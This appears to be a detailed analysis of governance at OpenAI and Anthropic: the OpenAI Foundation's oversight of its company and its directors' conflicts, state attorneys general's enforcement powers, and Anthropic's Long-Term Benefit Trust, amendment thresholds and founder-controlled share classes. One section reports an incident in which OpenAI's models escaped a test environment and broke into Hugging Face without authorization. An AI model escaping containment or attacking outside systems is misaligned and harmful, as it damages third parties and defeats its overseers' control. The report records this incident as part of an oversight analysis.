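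Taylor chairs both boards, and his testimony in the Musk trial gives some idea of how he sees the division of labor between the Foundation and the company. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this answer ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions. The question was about research, so Taylor may not have meant to describe everything the Foundation does, but the answer is still awkward coming from the chair of the body responsible for that oversight.

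The Foundation's hiring fits his description. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation named five senior staff in March, for life sciences, AI resilience, work with civil society, finance and operations. Two of them, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and former vice president Anna Makanju, came from OpenAI. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that it still had no chief executive. An executive who worked only for the Foundation could request information and prepare for disputes between board meetings, which part-time directors can rarely do.

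### Business interests outside OpenAI

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit made several directors' investments public. The amounts here come from the *OpenAI Report Card*, which links to filings and press reports for them.

The largest contract is with the AI chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed the $20 billion deal about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, all hold equity in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI customer service company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

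Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. These are probably the weakest of the reported conflicts. A bank wants a good price and a reliable product, which gives its chief executive little reason to let OpenAI release a dangerous model. Altman's stakes are a more serious concern. He says he has had no equity in OpenAI, so an overly generous contract with Helion could make him richer at OpenAI's expense.

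None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid. Corporate law allows a company to trade with its directors' other businesses. As a safeguard, the conflicted directors usually disclose their interest and leave the decision to the others. If Altman and D'Angelo both stayed out of the decision on the Cerebras contract, enough directors remained to approve it. The important facts are who took part, what they knew about the stakes, and whether anyone compared the price with what other chipmakers would charge.

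The memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and requires OpenAI Group to have audit and risk, pay, and nominations committees made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or who sat on them, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. The best public evidence of how the rules work is the Reddit deal, where Altman's recusal from the approval didn't keep him out of the negotiations. Even when someone recuses themselves from a vote, the executives negotiating the contract still know which companies their boss has invested in.

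According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation after the disclosures, and ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission asking it to scrutinize Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Neither step is a finding of wrongdoing. The letter may matter more in practice, because a company that lists its shares must disclose significant transactions with its directors and executives. A listing would therefore expose many details that the Foundation's directors have so far kept private.

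### Who can enforce the arrangement

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the clearest authority over the Foundation. They can sue if its directors neglect the mission, and they can enforce the specific promises it made in October 2025. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines and appoints no outside monitor, so California would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

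The Foundation is the only OpenAI entity that the memorandum names as a party, but many of the memorandum's promises concern what OpenAI Group will do, such as publishing an annual report or maintaining independent committees. If OpenAI Group broke one of these promises, California's most direct course would be to demand that the Foundation use its powers over the company. The Foundation's directors would then have to act against a board on which most of them sit. The state may have other legal routes to OpenAI Group, but the memorandum doesn't clearly provide one.

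California can also reopen the deal if OpenAI left out material facts, because its promise not to object depended on full disclosure of them. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit his agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta would need to show that OpenAI had withheld something important to his review, which is harder than showing that its leaders had behaved badly. A court might also hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had bought shares in reliance on it. An order to disclose more or to appoint different directors would be easier to obtain than one restoring the old structure.

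Under Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with its public purpose only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. When the recapitalization closed, 2% of OpenAI Group was worth about $10 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation easily meet the threshold, but few other shareholders could.

A stock market listing would lower the threshold considerably, to 2% of shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A modest investment fund, or a group of small shareholders who cared about AI safety, could then hold enough shares to sue. They would still find it hard to win, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision made by informed, disinterested directors unless no sensible person would approve it. Business ties could matter in court, because a director with a stake in the other side of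 a contract might not count as disinterested.

Investors are more likely to sue over lost profits than over neglect of the mission. They are also unlikely to enforce the separate safety rule, which requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation has the shares and the motive to sue, but its directors would be suing themselves.

Members of the public have no comparable right, even though OpenAI's mission is to benefit them. Musk, a co-founder, sued in federal court in California, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The memorandum did not prevent such a suit, since under one of its clauses it doesn't determine anyone's rights in other litigation. The case revealed testimony and financial records that no attorney general had published, but it did not change who controls the company. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker still described the business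 as controlled by the Foundation, under the structure the attorneys general had accepted a year earlier.

### Official action after the Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these enforcement powers came in July 2026. On the day it announced Vélez and Vince, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. A coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

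The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. His office can examine the incident under ordinary state law and can also ask whether the Foundation did its job. Other states can't enforce the memorandum because they aren't parties to it.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General's Office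 (2026) went further and issued a subpoena covering the Hugging Face attack and any related incident that July in which OpenAI's models acted without authorization.

A broader state investigation was already under way. On 12 June New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

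These inquiries could lead to fines or new restrictions, and they could produce evidence that California and Delaware later use. But consumer protection cases are about whether a company misled or harmed people, not whether a nonprofit's directors were loyal to their mission. Only the attorneys general who supervise the Foundation are well placed to pursue that second question.

They would face a difficult legal question. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It points out that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company also resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. These are strong signs of poor judgment, but the duty binds directors, and no public evidence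 shows that any director knew about these decisions at the time or weighed profit in making them. A stronger case might be that the directors failed to set up a system to bring such problems to their attention. For a Foundation director, that failure could breach the duty of care even if profit played no part in it.

### Checking the critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its nonprofit mission ahead of profits, and that the first year has proved this. Some of its claims rest on public documents, and others are interpretations. The table compares its main governance claims with the memorandum, the Foundation's announcements and other evidence.

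| Claim in the report card | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors stay off OpenAI Group's board | The Foundation's announcements and Delaware's account of Kolter's role agree | Correct |
| The Foundation added the second of them about six weeks before the deadline | Christiano joined on 9 September; the year ended on 28 October | Correct in substance, though it was seven weeks |
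| The Foundation did the "bare minimum" | The memorandum required one more director, but did not require that he join the safety committee or observe OpenAI Group's board | Fair about the number, less so about the role |
| The appointment looks like a "PR move" | No document establishes the motive, and the deadline also explains the timing | Advocates' judgment |
| OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission | The wording changed in a tax filing; the memorandum keeps the mission in the certificate of incorporation | Misleading |
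| The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly | OpenAI Group must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs; the clause doesn't mention the committee | Overstated |
| The directors' investments reveal a pattern of "self-dealing" | The ties are reported, but who approved each contract, and on what terms, is mostly unknown | Advocates' judgment |
| The agreement requires OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits | Foundation directors must serve the mission; OpenAI Group's directors must do so exclusively only on safety and security | Too broad |

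Not For Private Gain, another critic of OpenAI, opposed the restructuring but disagrees with the report card on the mission. It marks OpenAI as compliant with its promise to leave the mission unchanged, and credits the safety committee with having used its power to delay models. The two are closer on staffing. Not For Private Gain reads the clause about resources as covering whatever oversight reasonably requires, and considers OpenAI potentially in breach because the committee seems to have no staff of its own. This argument is better than the report card's because it uses the clause as written, but it depends on a services agreement between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that neither has published.

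This evidence does not establish the report card's broadest claim, that a year of conduct has proved its authors right. To show that directors put profit first, someone would need to identify a decision where profit and the mission conflicted and find out how the directors voted. The annual report that OpenAI Group must publish could describe such decisions. As of September 2026 the company had not published its first one, which was due in October, and under the memorandum it can decide how much detail to include.

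## Rules for changing the overseer: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing

Two attorneys general can go to court over the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends instead on the company's own charter and on contracts between the company and the trustees. Those documents also determine who can change the Trust, which limits how strong its oversight can be. If stockholders could abolish the Trust by an ordinary majority vote, they could end its power to elect directors as soon as it elected someone they strongly disliked. They might never need to hold the vote, because trustees who expected to lose it would be careful not to provoke one.

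A Trust that nobody could change would be risky too, because a mistake in its design would be permanent. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try".

Even a strict amendment rule doesn't stop a company from working around its overseer. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream brand then owned by Unilever, tried to end its sales in Israeli-controlled territories. In 2022 Unilever left the board in place but overrode it by giving an Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses. Fried and Reiter, as reported by Fortune (2026), conclude that the directors' resistance backfired entirely.

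### From a committee to a trust

In 2021, Anthropic's Series A investors agreed to funding documents that provided for an oversight body, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It also reworded its public purpose. The software developer Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

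The Trust replaced the committee in 2023. When its Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or for eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. The funding-based date came much sooner, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, which drew on the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the Trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November. Anthropic's reason for the gradual increase was that a young company often works best with few parties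 involved in its decisions, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues decide each year whether they stay. They are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's 2023 description of the trust doesn't include their pay or who sets it. Both would matter if a trustee came to rely on the income.

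The trustees can't dismiss executives themselves. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. A company spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had gained all its seats (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*).

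That is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because three directors would be a majority of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she could see a similar crisis happening there.

### Three ways to amend the Trust

Morley and colleagues, who drafted the Trust, describe a single set of amendment rules for the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. A change that materially altered the Trust needed the agreement of one of the following:

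- the trustees and the stockholders
- the trustees and the company's directors, but only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board
- a supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the Trust. Until November 2024, the trustees could amend it with the directors' agreement. Ending that option then was a sensible precaution, because from that point the trustees could choose most of the directors whose agreement they would have needed.

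The supermajority vote was the "failsafe" that let stockholders overrule the trustees. Anthropic didn't publish the required percentages when it introduced the Trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and quoted them in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve an amendment either in one overall vote or in separate votes by three groups. Two of these groups held preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually receive.

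| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| *Or* separate votes, all of which must pass: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |

The higher thresholds took effect a year after the Trust gained its third seat. Before then, simple majorities of the three groups were enough, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that overriding the trustees would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman called that description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, but thought it might refer to the trust agreement, which he had not seen.

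The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve such an amendment. On a five-member board that means four votes, so any two directors could block it. Once the Trust had elected two directors, stockholders could change its charter powers only if at least one of those directors agreed. Directors don't have to vote as the trustees wish, but the trustees could replace them. This strongly protected the Trust's powers in the charter, though it would not have helped if stockholders could change the trust agreement without the board.

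Another clause might have protected the Trust's charter powers even further. As Stein-Perlman read it, Anthropic couldn't take powers away from the holder of the Class T stock while the stock existed, and the stock would exist until the Trust chose to convert it. On this reading, no stockholder vote could have disempowered the Trust without its consent. But the thresholds would then have served almost no purpose, and Stein-Perlman suspected that he had misunderstood the clause.

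### How many votes stop an amendment

To illustrate the thresholds, suppose Anthropic has 1,000 shares besides the Trust's Class T stock. The founders hold 150, Series A investors hold 100, and later investors hold 550 voting shares and 200 non-voting preferred shares. The charter excluded non-voting preferred stock and Class T stock from the count, so the total is 800 votes.

| Threshold | Votes needed | Smallest block that defeats the overall vote | Smallest block if the 200 non-voting shares could vote |
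|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 600 of 800 | 201 | 251 |
| 85% | 680 of 800 | 121 | 151 |

Non-voting stock gives each remaining vote more weight, whether for or against an amendment. An opponent with 130 votes can keep the overall vote below 85%, but couldn't if the other 200 shares also had votes. Supporters need the holders of only 68% of all shares to reach the 85% threshold.

Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and critics worried that they could use their shares to abolish the Trust. Israel said in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares. If so, neither could vote for or against abolishing the Trust.

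An amendment that fails the overall vote can still pass through the separate votes. Suppose the opponent with 130 votes is a later investor. The other later investors have 420 of that group's 550 votes, or 76%, so the amendment passes if they, the founders and the Series A investors all support it. The opponent would need 138 votes to block it both ways. Before the thresholds rose in November 2025, it would have needed 275, half of the group's votes.

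Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% helped the founders even more. In this example, the founders have 150 votes and everyone else has 650. At 75%, the others need 600 votes to amend the Trust, so the founders cannot stop them. At 85%, the others need 680, so the founders can block an amendment if they vote together. The change protected the Trust from investors, but it would also have made the Trust depend more on the founders' goodwill.

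Nobody outside the company could tell whether the real numbers looked like this. Stein-Perlman tried to work out who held the votes and gave up, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. The thresholds applied only until Anthropic reorganized its shares for the listing, after which the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

### How quickly the Trust filled its seats

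Critics complained that the Trust was slow to use the power it already had. The table compares the seats the Trust could fill with the directors Anthropic has publicly described as the Trust's choices.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors identified as its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Planned election of the Trust's first director | 1 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves the Trust | 1 | 0 |
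| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves the Trust | 1 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent, joins the board | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | The Trust gains its second seat | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains its third seat | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins the Trust | 3 | 2 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins the Trust; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
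| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | At least 3 | 2, or 3 if the Trust chose Liddell |

The complaint is largely justified. Kreps joined about eight months after the planned date, and Hastings took the second seat ten months after it became available. Until Liddell arrived, the board consisted of Kreps, Hastings, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Other stockholders could elect only two of the five, so one of the Amodeis or Razavi must have held the third seat that the Trust could fill. The trustees may have chosen that person or left them in place. Either way, for more than a year after gaining the right to elect a majority, the Trust had not put a majority of new people on the board.

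Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment without saying who had made it, so it is unclear whether he was the third director the Trust had chosen. Vas Narasimhan had also joined the board by October 2026, according to The Standard.

The delays left Kreps as the only Trust director on a five-member board, so the other four directors could have approved a charter amendment that weakened the Trust. He and a second Trust director could have blocked such an amendment, and the Trust could have elected that director in July 2024 but did not do so until May 2025. There is no sign that anyone tried to use this gap, but closing it was entirely up to the trustees.

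Anthropic has not explained in detail publicly why seats went unfilled. Its 2023 account justifies phasing in the Trust's power, not leaving seats unfilled once the Trust has that power. The dates in the charter were not deadlines, and finding a good director can reasonably take several months. Anthropic's fundraising gave the Trust its majority two and a half years before the latest date in the charter, so the trustees may have expected more time. But under the charter's formula, they had eight months' warning. The search for a good candidate might explain the wait for Kreps, but it is a weaker explanation for the third seat.

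The trustees were also slow to replace their own departing members. Matheny's and Christiano's places were both empty from April 2024 until Fontaine filled one fourteen months later. Anthropic (2026) then announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson were leaving. Going by its announcements, that left only Cuéllar, Fontaine and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. Three trustees can still elect directors, but each has more work and more influence than the original design intended.

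Cuéllar then left the Trust within the year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor by its normal process. As the rules required, he had no financial stake in the company while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to avoid conflict with the executives who could offer it. Nothing public suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A rule against hiring trustees for a year or two after they leave would remove this incentive, although it might also discourage some good candidates from serving.

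### Whether the Trust was powerless

Before Stein-Perlman obtained the charter, AI Lab Watch had raised the possibility that the Trust was powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and Anthropic had not said how large a majority they needed. A few investors might have held enough shares to do so. AI Lab Watch argued that the threat of such a vote could be enough to keep the trustees from doing anything that stockholders disliked.

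It also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence that the percentages would look bad, since the company could easily have published them. This suspicion was reasonable but turned out to be mostly wrong about the charter. The thresholds were low at first and high from November 2025. Stein-Perlman found no major problems in the charter, although he warned that he had no legal training and could have missed a well-hidden loophole. In a later comment under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable".

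The charter also gave the Trust some warning of a takeover by requiring Anthropic to give it five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold. Someone could gather a controlling stake through several smaller purchases without triggering the notice. Five days is also a short time for part-time trustees to find replacement directors, though they could remove directors who supported the sale.

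Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which left other questions open. The company and some long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the agreement, and Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch initially feared that they could use this right to control the trustees. He later heard from someone outside the company that such provisions are normal in Delaware and apply only if trustees break the rules, but he had not verified this. Even if that is true, the provisions' effect depends on how the agreement defines the trustees' duties, because a hostile stockholder would have more grounds to sue over a vague duty than a precise one.

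One such duty, according to Morley and colleagues, is that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. If they elected directors willing to withhold a very profitable model for several years, investors might argue that the trustees had neglected profit, and the trustees might answer that the mission required it. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked whether the agreement obliges trustees to ensure that the company is profitable at all. The reader also asked whether a separate voting agreement among stockholders covered the Class T shares. If it did, someone else might be able to direct how the Trust votes.

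AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic could let an independent auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion on it, which would have answered most of these questions without revealing the whole text. Stein-Perlman also asked the company to promise to promptly announce important changes to the Trust. That promise would have been particularly useful because an amendment to an unpublished agreement could go unnoticed for years.

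Judging by the charter, the Trust probably had some formal power after November 2025. Its influence in practice is harder to judge. As far as is known, none of its appointments went against management's wishes. The trustees may have deferred to the executives or agreed with them about who would make a good director, and outsiders can't tell which. An appointment that the executives had openly opposed would have settled the question.

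### Governance experience or AI safety knowledge

Anthropic's first trustees came from AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Christiano was an AI alignment researcher, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Shah and Bahl ran international health and development charities. Robinson led Effective Ventures US, which was tied to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many people in it worry about advanced AI. In 2023, TheWrap presented these ties as a possible risk because some of the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman also had links to the movement.

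Later appointments drew the opposite concern. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Cuéllar was a former California Supreme Court justice who ran an international policy institute. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' backgrounds suit their main power, choosing directors, which requires judgment about people and experience of how boards work more than an ability to evaluate AI models. When the trustees appointed Fontaine, Anthropic also argued that AI would affect international security and democratic institutions, and Shah pointed to Fontaine's national security experience. Cuéllar had already worked on AI policy as co-lead of a California working group on frontier AI models.

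But Anthropic created the Trust mainly for extreme events. For example, it said the trustees could ensure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate new models for catastrophic risks. To do that, the trustees need to recognize when an evaluation is inadequate, or at least choose directors who can. In early 2026, the directors the Trust was known to have chosen had built a data company and a streaming service. The board member with the most experience in frontier AI research was Dario Amodei, whom the board was supposed to oversee.

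The trustees could make up for some of this by hiring their own experts, since they had a contractual right to request resources from the company. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees don't show whether they have done so. An independent adviser with access to the company's test results might have helped them more than a single technical trustee, who could leave for another job, as Christiano did in 2024.

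## Founder voting control: Anthropic's share classes after the listing

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave its seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote that later share sales cannot dilute. The listing structure also lets the Trust choose only three of the seven directors on its own. The Trust nominates a fourth, but that director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News (2026). Most descriptions credit the Trust with four seats without mentioning this condition.

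### Five classes of share

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, nearly five months after its first confidential draft, and amended it on 2 November (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*). The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
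| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with a condition on one seat | None |

General matters are the questions that all of a company's voting shareholders vote on. At Anthropic, they include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors who don't hold Trust seats.

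According to Mowshowitz, Google and Amazon own nonvoting Class N shares, and so will the public benefit fund to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock. None of the three can use these shares to influence who sits on the board. If an unaffiliated buyer, such as a pension fund, acquires the shares, they generally convert to Class A shares, which carry votes.

Mowshowitz reports that an employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares that employee has pledged to charity. An early employee who pledged 100,000 shares would therefore have about a hundred times as many Class E votes as a recent hire who pledged 1,000. Class E shares expire when the Class F share does.

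### A majority that share sales can't dilute

Founders who control listed companies usually do so through shares with several votes each. Mondaq's *Transfer Traps* explains that such shares often turn into ordinary one-vote shares when a founder transfers them. A founder's control can therefore shrink when they sell shares, and it can also shrink when the company issues new stock.

Suppose a founder owns 20 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 180 million shares with one vote each. The founder has 200 million of the 380 million votes, or 53%. If the company then sells another 50 million one-vote shares to pay for data centers, the founder's portion of the votes drops to 47%, and the other shareholders together can outvote the founder.

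Anthropic's founders don't face this problem, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes. Whenever Anthropic issues another Class A share, the Class F share gains about 1.004 votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the founders' voting power also doesn't depend on how much of the company they own.

Suppose Anthropic asks its shareholders to approve a new executive pay plan. Holders of 90% of the Class A votes oppose it, and Founder LLC supports it. The plan passes with about 55% of all votes, 50.1% from the Class F share and about 5% from the remaining Class A holders. Founder LLC could pass the plan even if every Class A holder opposed it, and could block it even if they all supported it.

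Low turnout strengthens the founders' position, because the 50.1% is a portion of all outstanding votes. If holders of only 70% of Class A votes take part, the Class F share carries about 59% of the votes cast. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion of these for the seven founders, including some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on other people's behalf.

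Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Class A holders cannot change the outcome of an election or any other stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote", a line quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. It also warns that the structure makes an unwanted merger harder, and that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

### The Trust's fourth seat

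Anthropic writes on the prospectus cover that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The word "generally" matters because, as Boston 25 News reports, the Trust directly elects only three directors and the general vote elects another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Mowshowitz calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

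In September, a draft of the prospectus named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, as two of the three directors in the general seats. It left the third seat open, according to The Straits Times.

If all four Class T directors agree, they can outvote the other three on anything the board decides by simple majority. They could dismiss Dario Amodei even if he, his sister and the third general director all voted to keep him. But if the director in the shared seat sides with the founders, the Trust's other three directors lose four votes to three. The trustees can't replace that director on their own, because removal also needs the committee's consent. Those three could still win if the third general director joined them, but that person would have been elected by the founders' votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California,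 Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

One empty Class T seat leaves three directors from the Trust and three from the general vote, so a motion to dismiss the chief executive fails if they split three to three. If the Trust fills that seat alone, the trustees can break the tie by electing someone. If it is the shared seat, the trustees and the committee must agree on a person, and either can keep the seat empty by refusing. The committee has more reason to refuse when the trustees want to remove an executive, because a tie leaves the executive in place. But a deadlocked board also couldn't approve the founders' own plans.

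The shared seat encourages both sides to choose a director whom neither regards as an opponent, and that director might settle disputes that would otherwise split the board. This would be valuable at a company whose founders saw OpenAI nearly collapse in 2023. But the Trust exists partly for times when the executives and the trustees disagree badly, which is when they are least likely to agree on a moderate director.

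### The controlled-company exemption

A nominating committee proposes candidates for the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this, so that executives don't choose the people who supervise them. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. An independent committee adds little if one shareholder can choose the board.

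Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, KSL (2026) reports in a story from Reuters. The usual justification doesn't fit this case well, because Anthropic's exemption depends on the Trust's control of the board but benefits an executive the Trust is supposed to check.

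Having one executive on this committee matters more at Anthropic than it would at most companies, because the committee can block the appointment or removal of the director who may decide whether the Trust has a majority. The exemption's importance depends on who else sits on the committee and how many votes consent requires. On a committee of three, two independent directors could outvote Daniela Amodei unless every member had a veto. The Associated Press expects the founders to control the committee, which would give them considerable power over the shared seat.

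Anthropic makes limited use of the controlled-company exemption. It told investors that a majority of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The exemption would also have let it forgo the independent majority or the fully independent compensation committee, but not the independent audit committee, which even controlled companies must have.

### Votes inside Founder LLC

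Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides for the whole share. Any four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. The other three can vote their own Class A shares the other way, but this wouldn't change the result of a simple majority vote.

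Benjamin Mann isn't a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying or selling too many shares, and the LLC can also remove a member for "cause". The rule about quitting discourages founders from resigning in protest. If a founder resigns because they think the company has become reckless, the people who stay no longer have to win that founder's vote. Resignation can still embarrass a company and alert the public, but a founder who wants to change Anthropic's course has a strong reason to stay.

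The number of votes needed falls as founders leave:

| Members of Founder LLC | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Can the vote tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The Class F share starts to lose its special votes | – |

With an even number of members, the tie-breaking rule could determine who controls the company. If a tie left the Class F share unvoted, the Class A holders would decide most questions. If the chief executive had a casting vote, he could direct 50.1% of the general vote with the support of only half the members.

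### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share begins to expire when only two founders or successors remain, and a transition period follows. Counting successors could make founder control last much longer. If a departing founder can pass their place to someone who shares their views, Founder LLC could keep three members long after most of the original seven had gone. Two of those three could then outvote all the Class A shareholders.

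Anthropic's sunset depends on the number of members, unlike the fixed-term one that Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed, and it gives outside shareholders no vote on extending founder control. Mowshowitz expects the sunset to take effect well after the date Anthropic anticipates for the "singularity", a point beyond which AI advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows. If he is right, the founders will still hold their majority when decisions about AI matter most.

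The rule against selling too many shares partly addresses another of Bebchuk and Kastiel's worries, that founders sell their stock but keep their votes. But Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Keeping that pledge would greatly reduce their financial interest in the company without reducing their votes, unless the limit on sales also covers gifts. This might help the mission, because founders with less to gain from a high share price have less reason to chase it. However, they would also lose less money if they managed the company badly.

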